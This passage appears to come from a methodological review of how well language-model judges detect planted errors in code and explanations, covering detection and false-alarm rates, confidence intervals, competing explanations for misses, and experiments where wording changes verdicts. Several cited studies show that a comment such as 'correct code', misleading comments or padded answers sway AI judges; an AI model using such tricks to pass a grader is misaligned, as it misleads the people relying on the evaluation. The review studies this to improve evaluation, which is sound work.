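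| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% / 57% | 93% / 87% | 94% / 84% | 0.26 → 0.10 |

The third prompt raised the detection rate of all five models but lowered their *J*, so detection rates alone would wrongly suggest an improvement. With the third prompt, GPT-4o caught four more bugs than with the first, but it also rejected 77 more correct programs. Its *d′* fell from about 2.6 to 2.1 and its *c* from about −0.6 to −1.7, so most of the change was in its tendency to reject programs. On MBPP, a larger set of Python exercises, the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 36% to 88%.

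Asking for an explanation did not always have this effect. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs with the second prompt than with the first. The request for a fix may matter more, since a model can only supply a fix if it finds something to correct.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct programs. Almost half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% were based on requirements that the task did not contain. To reduce these false alarms, the researchers ran both versions on tests when a model rejected a program and offered a fix. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or failed. This lowered the average false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 55% to 16%, but let through a few more wrong programs.

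Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because the benchmarks provide one reference solution per task and a short description can have more than one fair reading. All five models are more than a year old, so the rates are out of date.

### What counts as a catch

Some tests give a model credit for flagging an altered answer at all, while others also require it to locate the error or explain it correctly. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, instead requires the judge to flag the altered step and accept the unaltered version of the same step.

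Long documents are harder to score because a checker may report several problems. A tester can allow *k* guesses and give credit if any is right. Xi and colleagues allowed up to ten passages per paper and limited the passages' length so that a model could not highlight everything. Allowing more guesses raises the chance of succeeding by luck. A checker that picks *k* of *n* sentences at random will include the altered one with probability *k* ÷ *n*, so three random guesses would succeed 30% of the time in a ten-sentence explanation but almost never in a full paper.

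Testers who score a model's reason must decide how closely it has to match the recorded error. When models correctly rejected buggy code with the third prompt, Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the models' explanations with the recorded bug. The explanations described the symptom correctly at least 91% of the time for every model and benchmark, but named the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time.

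This gap partly reflects how the researchers classified bugs. In one example, a function that counts the digits of a number should loop until the number reaches zero, but the altered version stops at 12. The researchers classified this bug as misuse of a value. The model's explanation was that the loop stops too early and some of the counting logic is missing. The grader marked this as the wrong type, although a programmer could have fixed the bug from that explanation.

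A checker may also find a different error from the one the tester planted. This happened often in an experiment in *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026). Their software, ARATest, turns a claim such as "method A beats method B on every dataset" into a test that a computer can run on a paper's results. To compare ARATest with language models, they planted 553 faults in result tables from two machine-learning papers. Each fault made a required comparison fail. ARATest and two language-model judges then received the claim and the figures. Both judges used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and one also had a calculator.

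To earn credit, a judge had to say that the figures contradicted the claim and cite, with correct numbers, a comparison that the planted fault had affected. ARATest detected all 553 faults. The judge without a calculator detected 342 (62%), and the one with a calculator detected 319 (58%).

In many of their misses, the judges showed that the claim was false but cited a comparison other than the one with the planted fault. This happened in 127 of the 211 misses by the judge without a calculator and 75 of the 234 by the other judge. In one case, the judge without a calculator cited 10.9 against 11.0, while the planted fault was in 29.8 against 30.8. If any valid reason earned credit, the judges' detection rates would rise to 85% and 71%, respectively.

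This could happen because 265 of the 553 faults went into figures that already contradicted the claim somewhere else. A judge who found either contradiction would have been right to reject the claim. The stricter rule measures whether the judge found one particular fault, a different and harder task. To make the two rules agree, a tester would need to plant errors only in answers that are otherwise correct.

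The ranking of the two judges also depends on whether failed runs count as misses. The judge with a calculator failed to complete 53 runs, many of them because its input grew too long, and He and colleagues counted these as misses. On the inputs that both judges completed, it detected slightly more errors than the other judge, 318 against 307. Counting failed runs as misses makes sense for comparing products, but less sense for finding out whether a calculator helps a model check figures.

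ARATest's perfect score measures less than the judges' scores do, because ARATest received each claim already translated into exact comparisons. The experiment did not test how reliably a model can do that translation.

### Scoring by a drop in the average grade

A tester can also measure detection from a judge's average grade, without scoring individual verdicts. The judge grades a set of answers, then the tester plants errors in a growing share of them and records how far the average falls. This is convenient when the judge gives marks out of ten, or when only its average scores are available.

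For a judge that simply approves or rejects, the expected drop follows from *H* and *F*. If the tester alters a share *x* of the answers, then

approval rate = (1 − *x*)(1 − *F*) + *x*(1 − *H*) = (1 − *F*) − *Jx*

The approval rate falls linearly as *x* rises, by a total of *J* between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The checker with *H* = 0.6 and *F* = 0.1 would approve 90% of the answers if none were altered, 65% if half were, and 40% if all were. Collot and colleagues derive the same relationship to explain why *J* is a good measure for choosing judges.

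Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, ran a planted-error test on 13,472 Python answers, 32 for each of 421 problems. Fetanat added one surplus bracket to a growing share of the answers. Python cannot run a program with an unmatched bracket, so every altered answer was wrong. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, read each answer alongside a reference solution and replied with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

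The judge approved 84.1% of the answers without the extra bracket and 60.2% of the same answers with it, a drop of about 24 points. With about 60% of the answers altered, the formula predicts an approval rate of just under 70%, and the actual rate was 69.2%. The drop shows how much the bracket affected the judge's verdicts, but it is not quite *J*, because many of the original answers were already wrong and the judge was right to reject some of them.

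The damage barely showed in a different average, Pass@32, which code benchmarks often report. It is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers succeeds. When the judge decided which answers succeeded, Pass@32 was 96.2% with no answers altered, 96.0% with 60% altered, and 91.9% when no answer could run. A judge that approves 60% of broken answers will usually approve at least one in a batch of 32, so the score hardly changes until the judge rejects nearly all of them.

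Fetanat had seen a similar pattern in a repeat of an earlier evaluation. One model's share of invalid Python rose from 0.4% to 67% between the two runs, and Fetanat could not establish why. The model's Pass@32, as scored by the judge, fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. Python's syntax check, which takes almost no computing, caught the invalid code immediately.

The judge in this study was an older model that could not reason before answering, and a current one would probably notice more of the brackets. But counting only the best of many attempts would still hide errors if the judge approves a fair share of wrong answers. Testers who score by a drop in grades should therefore average over all answers.

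### How many answers a test needs

All of these scores are estimates, and many tests are too small to make them precise. The sample size for a detection rate is the number of altered answers, as Anglin (2026) points out for the equivalent rate in text classification in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. For a false-alarm rate, it is the number of clean controls. In the 200-answer example, *H* is estimated from only 40 answers.

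A 95% confidence interval gives a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results:

[*r* + *q*²/2*n* ± *q*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *q*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *q*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of answers used to measure it, and *q* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula moves the centre of the interval slightly towards one half. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width or extending below 0 or above 1.

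In the example, the intervals are 45% to 74% for *H* and 6% to 16% for *F*. Combining them by a standard method gives an interval for *J* of about 0.34 to 0.64. The uncertainty in *F* matters a great deal when errors are rare. With 1% of answers wrong and *H* fixed at 0.6, about 9% of alarms would be right if *F* were 6%, but only about 4% if *F* were 16%. Narrowing the interval for *H* to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 370 altered answers.

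A perfect result from a small sample can be misleading. Neither judge in the ARATest experiment raised a false alarm, but there were only 19 valid controls, so the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 17%. He and colleagues call this weak evidence. Accuracy was no more informative, because 485 of the 504 distinct inputs contradicted the claim. A judge that rejected every input would have been right 96% of the time, compared with 91% for the better of the two judges.

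A test with many errors in a few documents has a smaller effective sample than its error count suggests, because errors in the same document tend to be easy or hard to detect together. If each document has *m* errors and the results within a document have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size is roughly the total number of errors divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 errors in each of 20 papers and a correlation of 0.2, the 400 errors give about as much information as 83 independent ones. The 553 faults in the ARATest experiment came from only two papers, and He and colleagues reported their detection rates without uncertainty intervals.

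Repeated runs on the same answer raise the same problem. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models play strategic games, intervals that kept related trials together were typically about four times as wide as intervals that treated every trial as independent. Repeated runs still show how stable a checker is. Over five runs, the ARATest judge without a calculator gave the same verdict every time on 396 of the 504 inputs, and the judge with a calculator did so on 259.

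## Four readings of a low detection rate

A checker flags a planted conceptual error only if four conditions hold. The altered claim must be wrong. The checker must have learned the fact that contradicts it, apply that fact while reading, and consider the conflict serious enough to report. When the detection rate is low, at least one of these conditions often fails, but nobody can tell which from the rate alone.

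A low detection rate has four common explanations. The fluency reading is that the checker lacks the knowledge and judges by how the text sounds. The unused-knowledge reading is that the checker has the knowledge but does not apply it when checking. The artefact reading is that the rate reflects how the tester built and ran the test. The passing-weakness reading is that the rate describes particular models, and better ones will detect more errors. Someone who accepts the fluency reading would keep models away from specialised review, while someone who accepts the unused-knowledge reading would try different instructions first.

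### Fluency without knowledge

A person who understood quantum computing would notice the error in the claim that Shor's algorithm speeds up all NP-complete problems. The checker approves the claim, so it does not understand quantum computing, and when it explains the subject correctly, it is only reproducing the way such explanations usually go.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to fully holding this view. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which the words so far make some next words more likely than others. They argue that nothing in this process separates true continuations from false ones, so "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". They also deny that models have any internal way to monitor their own errors. On their account,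 more data and larger models make the output more convincing without changing how the model produces it.

This is a conceptual argument, and detection rates can hardly confirm or refute it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that the problem persists even when a model's answers are accurate, so a checker that caught every planted error would not change their minds. To make the argument testable, one has to add that judging by plausibility leads to mistakes, and in particular that the checker misses false claims when they read well.

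*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) defends a version of that claim. When researchers inserted factual statements that broke the flow of the reasoning accompanying an answer, almost every model became less likely to accept the answer. The paper concludes that natural fluency is a key factor in misleading models into approving answers. But it supports the claim only in part, because it also concludes that both weak and strong models can identify problems in the reasoning if they are conspicuous enough.

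Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, draw a similar distinction from an error-detection test, writing that fluency does not guarantee "telling whether text is right". They asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. Models that translated competently did little better than chance, and the best reached a correlation of only 0.36 between its verdicts and the correct ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models mostly erred by accepting bad sentences. However, the linguists who wrote the sentences had selected the ones that models found hardest, and a model's failure to notice a grammatical error is little evidence of how well it understands a technical subject such as complexity theory.

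The inference is weakest at its first premise, that anyone who understood the field would notice the error. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in the larger trial, though many of them must have known the methods involved. How much a miss tells us depends on how often a knowledgeable checker would also miss the error:

odds of ignorance after a miss = odds before × (miss rate if ignorant ÷ miss rate if knowledgeable)

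If knowledgeable checkers miss 70% of errors, a miss can raise the odds that a checker lacks the relevant knowledge by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. If they miss only 5%, the factor can be as high as 20.

A defender of the fluency reading can reply that human reviewers miss errors because they are busy and often stop early, and that these reasons don't apply to a model given 200 words and told to look for errors. This reply is reasonable for short explanations but weaker for whole papers. Even if it succeeds, a miss shows only that the checker did not know one fact. Many competent programmers are hazy about NP-completeness, and we would not conclude from this that they judge programs by how fluently they are described.

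### Knowledge that checking does not call up

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) stated the unused-knowledge reading early and clearly in *Won't Get Fooled Again*. They asked models questions that rested on a false assumption, such as whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 answered that tigers' eggs are bigger, but when asked whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly said no. The researchers concluded that models "already possess the knowledge required to rebut such questions" and that the difficulty lies in activating it. Further training on 256 such questions brought models with more than a billion parameters above 70% accuracy in telling false assumptions from true ones. This training probably taught the models to object, since so few examples could hardly have taught them the many facts that the test questions involved.

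The argument depends on the direct question. MACAW, one of the models tested, accepted the question about tigers' eggs and also said, when asked directly, that tigers lay eggs. Its mistake looks like ignorance, while GPT-3's does not, and the original question alone could not have shown the difference.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made the comparison tighter by keeping the error the same and changing only who appeared to have made it. In one of the examples, the wrong answer to 1 + 1 appears either in the user's message or as something the model has already written. The model corrects the user but lets its own supposed answer stand. Tsui measured the difference as

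blind spot = 1 − (success rate on the model's own supposed errors ÷ success rate on the user's)

where success means reaching the correct final answer despite the error. Across 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. A word that carries no information about the problem cannot have supplied missing knowledge.

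This is good evidence that models can fail to use what they know, but it doesn't apply directly to planted-error tests. The checker in such a test usually reads an answer that appears to be someone else's, and Tsui's models did well in that condition. When models in the same study saw their own natural errors presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could catch those errors but had not done so earlier. The errors they still missed, as Tsui points out, could reflect either missing or unused knowledge.

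Other work finds a similar gap in other tasks:

- Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, had models choose which of two similar scientists fitted a description, then asked about the relevant facts separately. Many wrong choices came from models that answered the separate questions correctly.
- *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares a direct request to verify a false statement with a request for reading on the same statement. Most of the seven models objected less often when they were asked for reading.
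- Afane, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Audit*, write that models "frequently accept faulty assumptions rather than questioning them", which suggests unused knowledge, although they did not ask the models about the same points directly.

Researchers can also look for the knowledge inside the model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports on 125 misleading prompts given to Minerva-7B, a small language model. The prompts asserted the opposite of 25 facts, using five wordings for each. The model gave 29 false answers, and in 25 of these cases the researchers could read the true answer from its internal activity. The wording made a large difference. For the same 25 facts, one wording led to 18 errors and another to 3. But a model can't necessarily use the information that researchers can extract from it when it forms its answer.

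The inference most open to doubt is that a model that can state the right answer has what it needs to reject the wrong one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but accepted both answers when asked to verify each one. Their training had taught them the new fact but not that the old one was now false. A checker could likewise explain Shor's algorithm correctly and still accept an incompatible claim about it, because it had never learned that the two conflict.

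The same study also gives a reason to doubt the unused-knowledge reading. Models learning new facts could accept right answers and reject wrong ones before they could produce the facts themselves. For simple facts, then, checking is usually easier than producing, and a model that can state a fact should normally be able to reject a false version when asked about it. If checkers still miss errors on points they know, it may be because nobody asked about the particular claim, which was one sentence among many.

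### An artefact of the test

The same checker can have different detection rates depending on which errors are planted. Davidson and colleagues remark that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a model abandoned a wrong answer in 75% of trials when the answer was hard to reject, 93% when it was easy to reject and 99% when it was unrelated to the question. A tester could report any of these figures as the model's ability to detect errors.

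Detection also depends on the kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), each check was repeated five times. Every contradiction was caught all five times, but only 42% of omissions were caught even once. The paper also acknowledges that giving models the same question as people "conflates verifier capability with prompt framing". Given these problems, and the invalid items and shifting thresholds described earlier, a low rate might seem to contain no information about the checker.

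Planted errors can bias detection rates in either direction. The filters in *FLAWS* removed the errors that a strong model could find, which pushed detection rates down. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports the opposite bias for planted errors in database queries: "fault injection overstates real-world detection". Anyone who dismisses a low rate as an artefact therefore has to show that the test was too hard, not just that it was artificial.

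A detection rate depends on the test, but it also reflects the checker, and the size of some test artefacts is known. Suppose a checker flags 40% of the planted errors, and an audit finds that 17.5% of them are not clearly errors. Even if the checker passed every doubtful item, it would have caught only 40 of every 82.5 real errors, or about 48%. Invalid items would then explain about eight points of the shortfall, and more than half of the real errors would still be undetected. Clean controls similarly limit how much of the shortfall a cautious threshold can explain. If two checkers are given the same test under the same instructions and one has a much higher *J*, the difference comes from the checkers.

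### A passing weakness

A detection rate describes a particular model at a particular date, and many published rates are for models that few people still use. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that models missed over half of degraded answers, but the best model it tested was GPT-4 Turbo. The clearest improvement is in step-by-step reasoning. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reported that models failed to find the errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that newer models scored close to the maximum on some of the same tasks.

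Von Recum and colleagues attribute the improvement to "emerging metacognitive capabilities", meaning that models trained to reason at length have started to monitor their own thinking. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say models lack this ability. The scores don't resolve this disagreement, because von Recum's group takes them as a sign of self-monitoring while Quattrociocchi's group considers them irrelevant. But they are a reason not to infer from an old failure that models cannot find errors.

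Extrapolating to specialised subjects is less secure. Tyen and colleagues chose step-by-step tasks such as arithmetic and word sorting partly because finding the mistakes takes no expertise. A model can improve at following steps without learning more about quantum cryptography. In the grammar test, letting models reason helped error detection less than it helped translation, and it made some models worse at detecting errors.

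The amount written about a subject may also limit detection. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share-index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models became reliable at both stating and verifying prices and scores for more recent years, but were not fully reliable at both for lottery numbers in any year. A narrow technical field may have nearly as little written about it. However, a checker can sometimes derive a formula it has never read about, whereas nobody can work out winning lottery numbers, and models have become much better at derivations.

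Even a steep rise in detection rates from older to newer models would not explain why the older models missed errors. A newer model may score higher because it has more knowledge, applies its knowledge better or is less influenced by style, and the score alone would not distinguish these causes.

### What each reading predicts

A tester would expect different measurements under each reading. The table lists these expectations for each reading taken alone, in the testable form described above.

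| Question | Fluency without knowledge | Knowledge not used | Artefact of the test | Passing weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does wording sway verdicts when the content is the same? | Yes, strongly | Only if wording affects what the checker recalls | Only where editing left traces or the threshold moved | Yes for older models, less for newer ones |
| Do models miss errors on points they know? | Yes, and stating the rule first does not help | Yes, and stating the rule first helps | Rarely, once invalid items are out | Yes for older models, rarely for newer ones |
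| Do instructions and source material change the result? | A source helps by giving the checker text to compare; instructions do little | Instructions to recall or test each claim raise *J*; a source adds little more | Yes, but often by raising detections and false alarms together | Less and less, as newer models check well without help |
| Do current models miss conceptual errors more than slips? | Yes, if both read equally well | Yes, until something prompts the relevant rule | No, once both kinds are equally subtle and valid | The gap is small or closing |
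| Do planted errors behave like natural ones? | Natural errors by models are harder, because models find that wording likely | Broadly yes, on points the model knows | No | Detection of both rises with newer models |

Both the unused-knowledge reading and the fluency reading predict that a model will miss errors on points it can state correctly. On the fluency reading, a correct statement of the rule is itself just likely text, so a model could recite the rule and then approve a violation of it. To distinguish the two readings, a test can check whether the model catches the error after stating the rule. If a checker that has just written "factoring is not known to be NP-complete" then rejects the false claim about Shor's algorithm, it had the knowledge and needed a prompt to use it. If it still accepts the claim, the correct statement did not affect its judgement, which fits the fluency reading.

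Which kind of help raises a model's detection rate matters more than how much the rate rises. A model that didn't know the relevant fact should improve when given a textbook passage, whereas one that knew the fact but missed the error should improve almost as much when told to examine each claim. Testers therefore need to compare results with no help, with instructions alone, and with instructions plus a source. They also need the false-alarm rate for each condition, because the help may only have made the model more willing to report errors.

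### Readings that can be true together

Most of the readings are compatible, because they concern different conditions for a detection. Take an invented test in which 90% of the planted errors are real. The checker knows the relevant fact for 85% of those, calls it up in 70% of the cases where it knows it, and reports 80% of the conflicts it then finds. If it flags nothing else, its detection rate is

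0.90 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.43

No single failure is severe, but together they make the checker miss more than half of the planted errors. If a newer model recalls the relevant fact in 90% of cases instead of 70%, the detection rate rises to 55%. That part of the weakness was temporary, but the invalid items would still keep the rate of justified flags from exceeding 90%.

The fluency and unused-knowledge readings conflict if both are about the same checker and the same point, since the checker lacks the knowledge on the first reading and has it on the second. Both can still hold for one checker on different points. It might know the basics of quantum algorithms and fail to apply them, but know little more than the vocabulary of a recent attack on quantum hardware. A weaker claim about fluency, that smooth wording is one reason a checker does not recall what it knows, fits well with unused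 knowledge. On that view, polished errors are harder to catch even though the checker has the relevant knowledge.

The passing-weakness reading is compatible with any explanation of why today's models miss errors, unless that explanation implies that models will always miss them. The artefact reading rules out the other readings only if the test accounts for every miss. If it accounts for only some, the other readings can still explain the rest, and the number left to explain can differ by type of error within one test. Finding a slip by tracing the code takes little specialised knowledge, so a low detection rate on such slips must come from careless reading, a cautious threshold for reporting errors, or bad test items.

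## Whether polished wording sways the verdict

A model may accept a false claim because it is well written. A tester can check this by changing an answer's wording or formatting without changing its correctness. If the model's verdicts then change by more than they normally vary between runs, the wording or formatting has influenced them.

### Changes to the surface of code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 2,000 programs in five languages that people had submitted to programming contests. Half were correct and half gave wrong answers, so the errors were natural ones. The team removed all comments and then altered each program in six ways, none of which affected what it computed:

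- a comment at the top reading "correct code"
- a comment saying that an expert had written the program
- a comment saying that a beginner had written it
- two or three comments that misdescribed what the program did
- random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never used

Six models judged whether each program did its task, under instructions to reason before giving a verdict. The table shows GPT-4o's results, averaged over the five languages.

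| Version of the program | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60% | 14% | 0.46 |
| "Correct code" | 49% | 7% | 0.41 |
| Expert author | 57% | 12% | 0.45 |
| Random names | 55% | 14% | 0.41 |
| Unused function | 61% | 18% | 0.43 |
| Beginner author | 66% | 19% | 0.47 |
| Misleading comments | 77% | 38% | 0.39 |

The "correct code" comment made GPT-4o miss more wrong programs but also reject fewer correct ones, so *J* fell only slightly. Other models reacted more strongly. Llama 3.1 70B's detection rate fell from 79% to 57% and its false-alarm rate from 47% to 21%, so its *J* rose from 0.32 to 0.36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's detection rate fell from 79% to 63%, with no change in *J*. The comment seems mainly to have made the models more likely to approve programs, whether correct or wrong.

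The misleading comments had the largest effect on GPT-4o, and they made it stricter. They are also the least superficial of the six changes, because a comment that misstates what a program does is an error, and a human reviewer might well object to it. But the instructions asked only whether the code worked. In one example from Moon and colleagues, the judge accepted the false description and used it to argue that a correct program was wrong.

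With random names, by contrast, GPT-4o caught fewer wrong programs but rejected as many correct ones as before, so it had become slightly worse at telling them apart. The team's examples suggest that random names made the judge reason wrongly about the code, whereas a comment calling a wrong program correct made it approve the program despite reasoning soundly. These are individual cases that the team picked out, but they fit the rates in the table.

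Moon and colleagues also varied the amount of decoration in the Python programs and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on them. Even two-letter random names made the model more lenient than the original, meaningful names did, and longer names increased the effect. Adding eight unused functions lowered its detection rate from 64% to 47% and its false-alarm rate from 20% to 11%. The extra functions also made the programs several times longer, so the model may have been responding to length rather than apparent sophistication.

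Larger models were not reliably harder to sway. Misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 percentage points, compared with 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The average shift was 19.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 11.7 for the 8-billion-parameter version. These results don't show that size made models more vulnerable, because the small models had less room to get worse. Even without any comments, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 21% of the correct programs and GPT-4o mini 44%, while GPT-4o accepted 86%. The "correct code" comment also swayed the smaller Llama model more than the larger one (28.7 points against 24.7).

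### A rewritten program that still works

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) changed the code itself rather than its comments, to test whether models that correctly approved a program had understood it or been lucky. They took 332 correct Java and Python programs that both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo had approved, and made two new versions of each. One was a mutant, in which a tool had inserted a small bug. The other was an equivalent rewrite, which looked different but behaved identically, made for example by turning one kind of loop into another, swapping two statements whose order didn't matter, or renaming a variable. In the binary search shown earlier, a tester could reverse the last comparison and swap the two branches that follow it.

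Both models rejected at least 88% of the mutants, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected 97% of the Python ones. A model could achieve these rates by understanding the code or by approving only programs that look familiar. The rewrite helps distinguish these explanations, because a model that understands what the program does should reject the mutant but still accept the rewrite.

| Judge | Java rewrites accepted | Python rewrites accepted |
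|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 46% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected more than half of the working Python rewrites, so much of its apparent success with the mutants may have come from rejecting any altered code. GPT-4 Turbo did better, detecting 97% of the Python mutants and wrongly rejecting 36% of the working rewrites, which gives a *J* of 0.61. If the only controls had been the original programs, *J* would have been 0.97, because the model had already approved all of them.

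Some rejections of the rewritten programs may be due to chance in the first round rather than to the rewriting. GPT-4 Turbo had approved only 46% of all the correct Python programs in the study, and the 332 programs were those that it and GPT-3.5 Turbo happened to approve. It might also have rejected some of them if it had judged them again unchanged. Crupi and colleagues asked for new verdicts only on the two altered versions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

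### Polished and padded explanations

The test closest to the invented item about Shor's algorithm is in Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They used 2,092 questions on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. For most of them, GPT-4o expanded the known correct answer into a short explanation. It then wrote a flawed version with one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstatement or a missing condition. The judge saw both answers and chose the one it rated better.

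Each pair of answers came in three forms. The plain form was the original. For the polished form, GPT-4o rewrote the answers in a more formal and authoritative tone at roughly the same length. For the padded form, it expanded only the flawed answer, to about twice its length. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer in both of the forms compared.

| Judge | Right in plain and polished forms | Right in plain and padded forms |
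|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 93% |

Polishing changed a judge's choice in only 2% to 9% of pairs. This suggests that a formal tone does little to hide an error from a judge that also sees the correct answer. But because both answers were polished, the flawed one never had the advantage in style, and a polished wrong answer might still beat a plainly written correct one.

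Padding favoured the flawed answer and changed the choice in 6% to 41% of pairs. The effect was large for the weaker judges, but it was an effect of length rather than elegance. The instructions may also have contributed, because judges had to choose the answer that was "more accurate, complete, and reliable". A judge that missed the error in the longer answer could reasonably have rated it more complete.

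The judges that padding affected least were also the best at spotting invented facts. The rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.96, but with only seven judges, this describes only the group tested. The pattern suggests that length has little influence on a judge that clearly detects the error, but can decide the verdict when the judge barely detects it.

### Reasoning that does not flow

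*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* tests the effect of fluency by making good prose worse. Judges received a factual question, a short answer from the small open model Qwen3-8B and the reasoning behind it. In some versions, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that an adult skeleton typically has 206 bones. The answers were the same in every version, and 44.8% of them were right. The table shows how often each judge passed the answer.

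| Judge | Answer alone | With reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 91% | 61% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 87% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 85% | 75% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 49% | 18% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 24% | 1% | 2% |

Irrelevant facts at the start lowered every judge's pass rate, though Llama's hardly changed. Irrelevant facts at the end usually had a much smaller effect. In both positions, the pass rate of DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the stronger judges, changed the most relative to its original value.

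These drops do not show that the judges got better at detecting errors. With the irrelevant facts at the start, DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1% of the answers when nearly 45% were right, so it must have withheld approval from almost every correct answer. The judges also had to choose between "certain" and "uncertain" rather than between right and wrong. They may have lost confidence in an answer whose reasoning began with unrelated facts about skeletons and oceans, as many people would.

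Unlike the "correct code" comment, unaltered reasoning made both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In this part of the study, DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and the reasoning. GPT-4o withheld approval from 83% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers, but from 13% when it also saw the reasoning, and its *J* fell from 0.77 to 0.09. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate fell from 88% to 37%, its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 22%, and its *J* fell from 0.80 to 0.15.

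The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning misled the judges because it was plausible and well organised. That may be so, but the reasoning also contained arguments and supposed facts, which can persuade a judge however they are worded. The judges also had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning first, which probably made it harder to check what they read.

### What a swayed verdict proves

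In all four experiments, verdicts depended partly on features that have no bearing on whether the answer is right. This is a serious fault in a reviewer, and it supports part of the fluency reading, but it does not show that the checker lacks knowledge of the subject. In the trial of positive-outcome bias, human reviewers found fewer errors when the result was positive, which does not mean that those who read that version knew less about research methods.

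Signal detection theory helps to explain how a checker can know a subject and still be swayed by polished wording. Suppose a checker's evidence that an answer is wrong comes mostly from the content, but polished wording lowers the total by half a standard deviation. Suppose also that one checker has a weak grasp of the subject (*d′* = 1) and another a strong grasp (*d′* = 4), and that each sets its threshold midway between the evidence curves for correct and wrong answers.

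| Checker | Detection rate, plain wording | Detection rate, polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grasp | 69% | 50% |
| Strong grasp | 98% | 93% |

Wording has the same influence on both checkers, but it lowers the weaker one's score by 19 points and the stronger one's by 4 or 5. A large style effect can therefore mean that a checker has little other evidence to go on, and such a checker may have partial knowledge or none. Li and colleagues' finding about padding fits this pattern.

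A checker that judged only by surface would have a *J* of 0 on right and wrong answers that read equally well. The judges in these experiments mostly did much better. GPT-4o's *J* on Moon and colleagues' programs stayed between 0.39 and 0.47 whatever the decoration, and GPT-4 Turbo distinguished most mutants from working rewrites. Every judge in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* preferred the correct answer in at least 83% of pairs both before and after polishing. The exceptions came from the experiment on reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a *J* close to 0 when irrelevant facts opened the reasoning, because it passed almost nothing. When the judges read reasoning that DeepSeek-V3.1 had written, five of the six had a *J* below 0.1, but all five had scored above 0.5 on the same answers without the reasoning.

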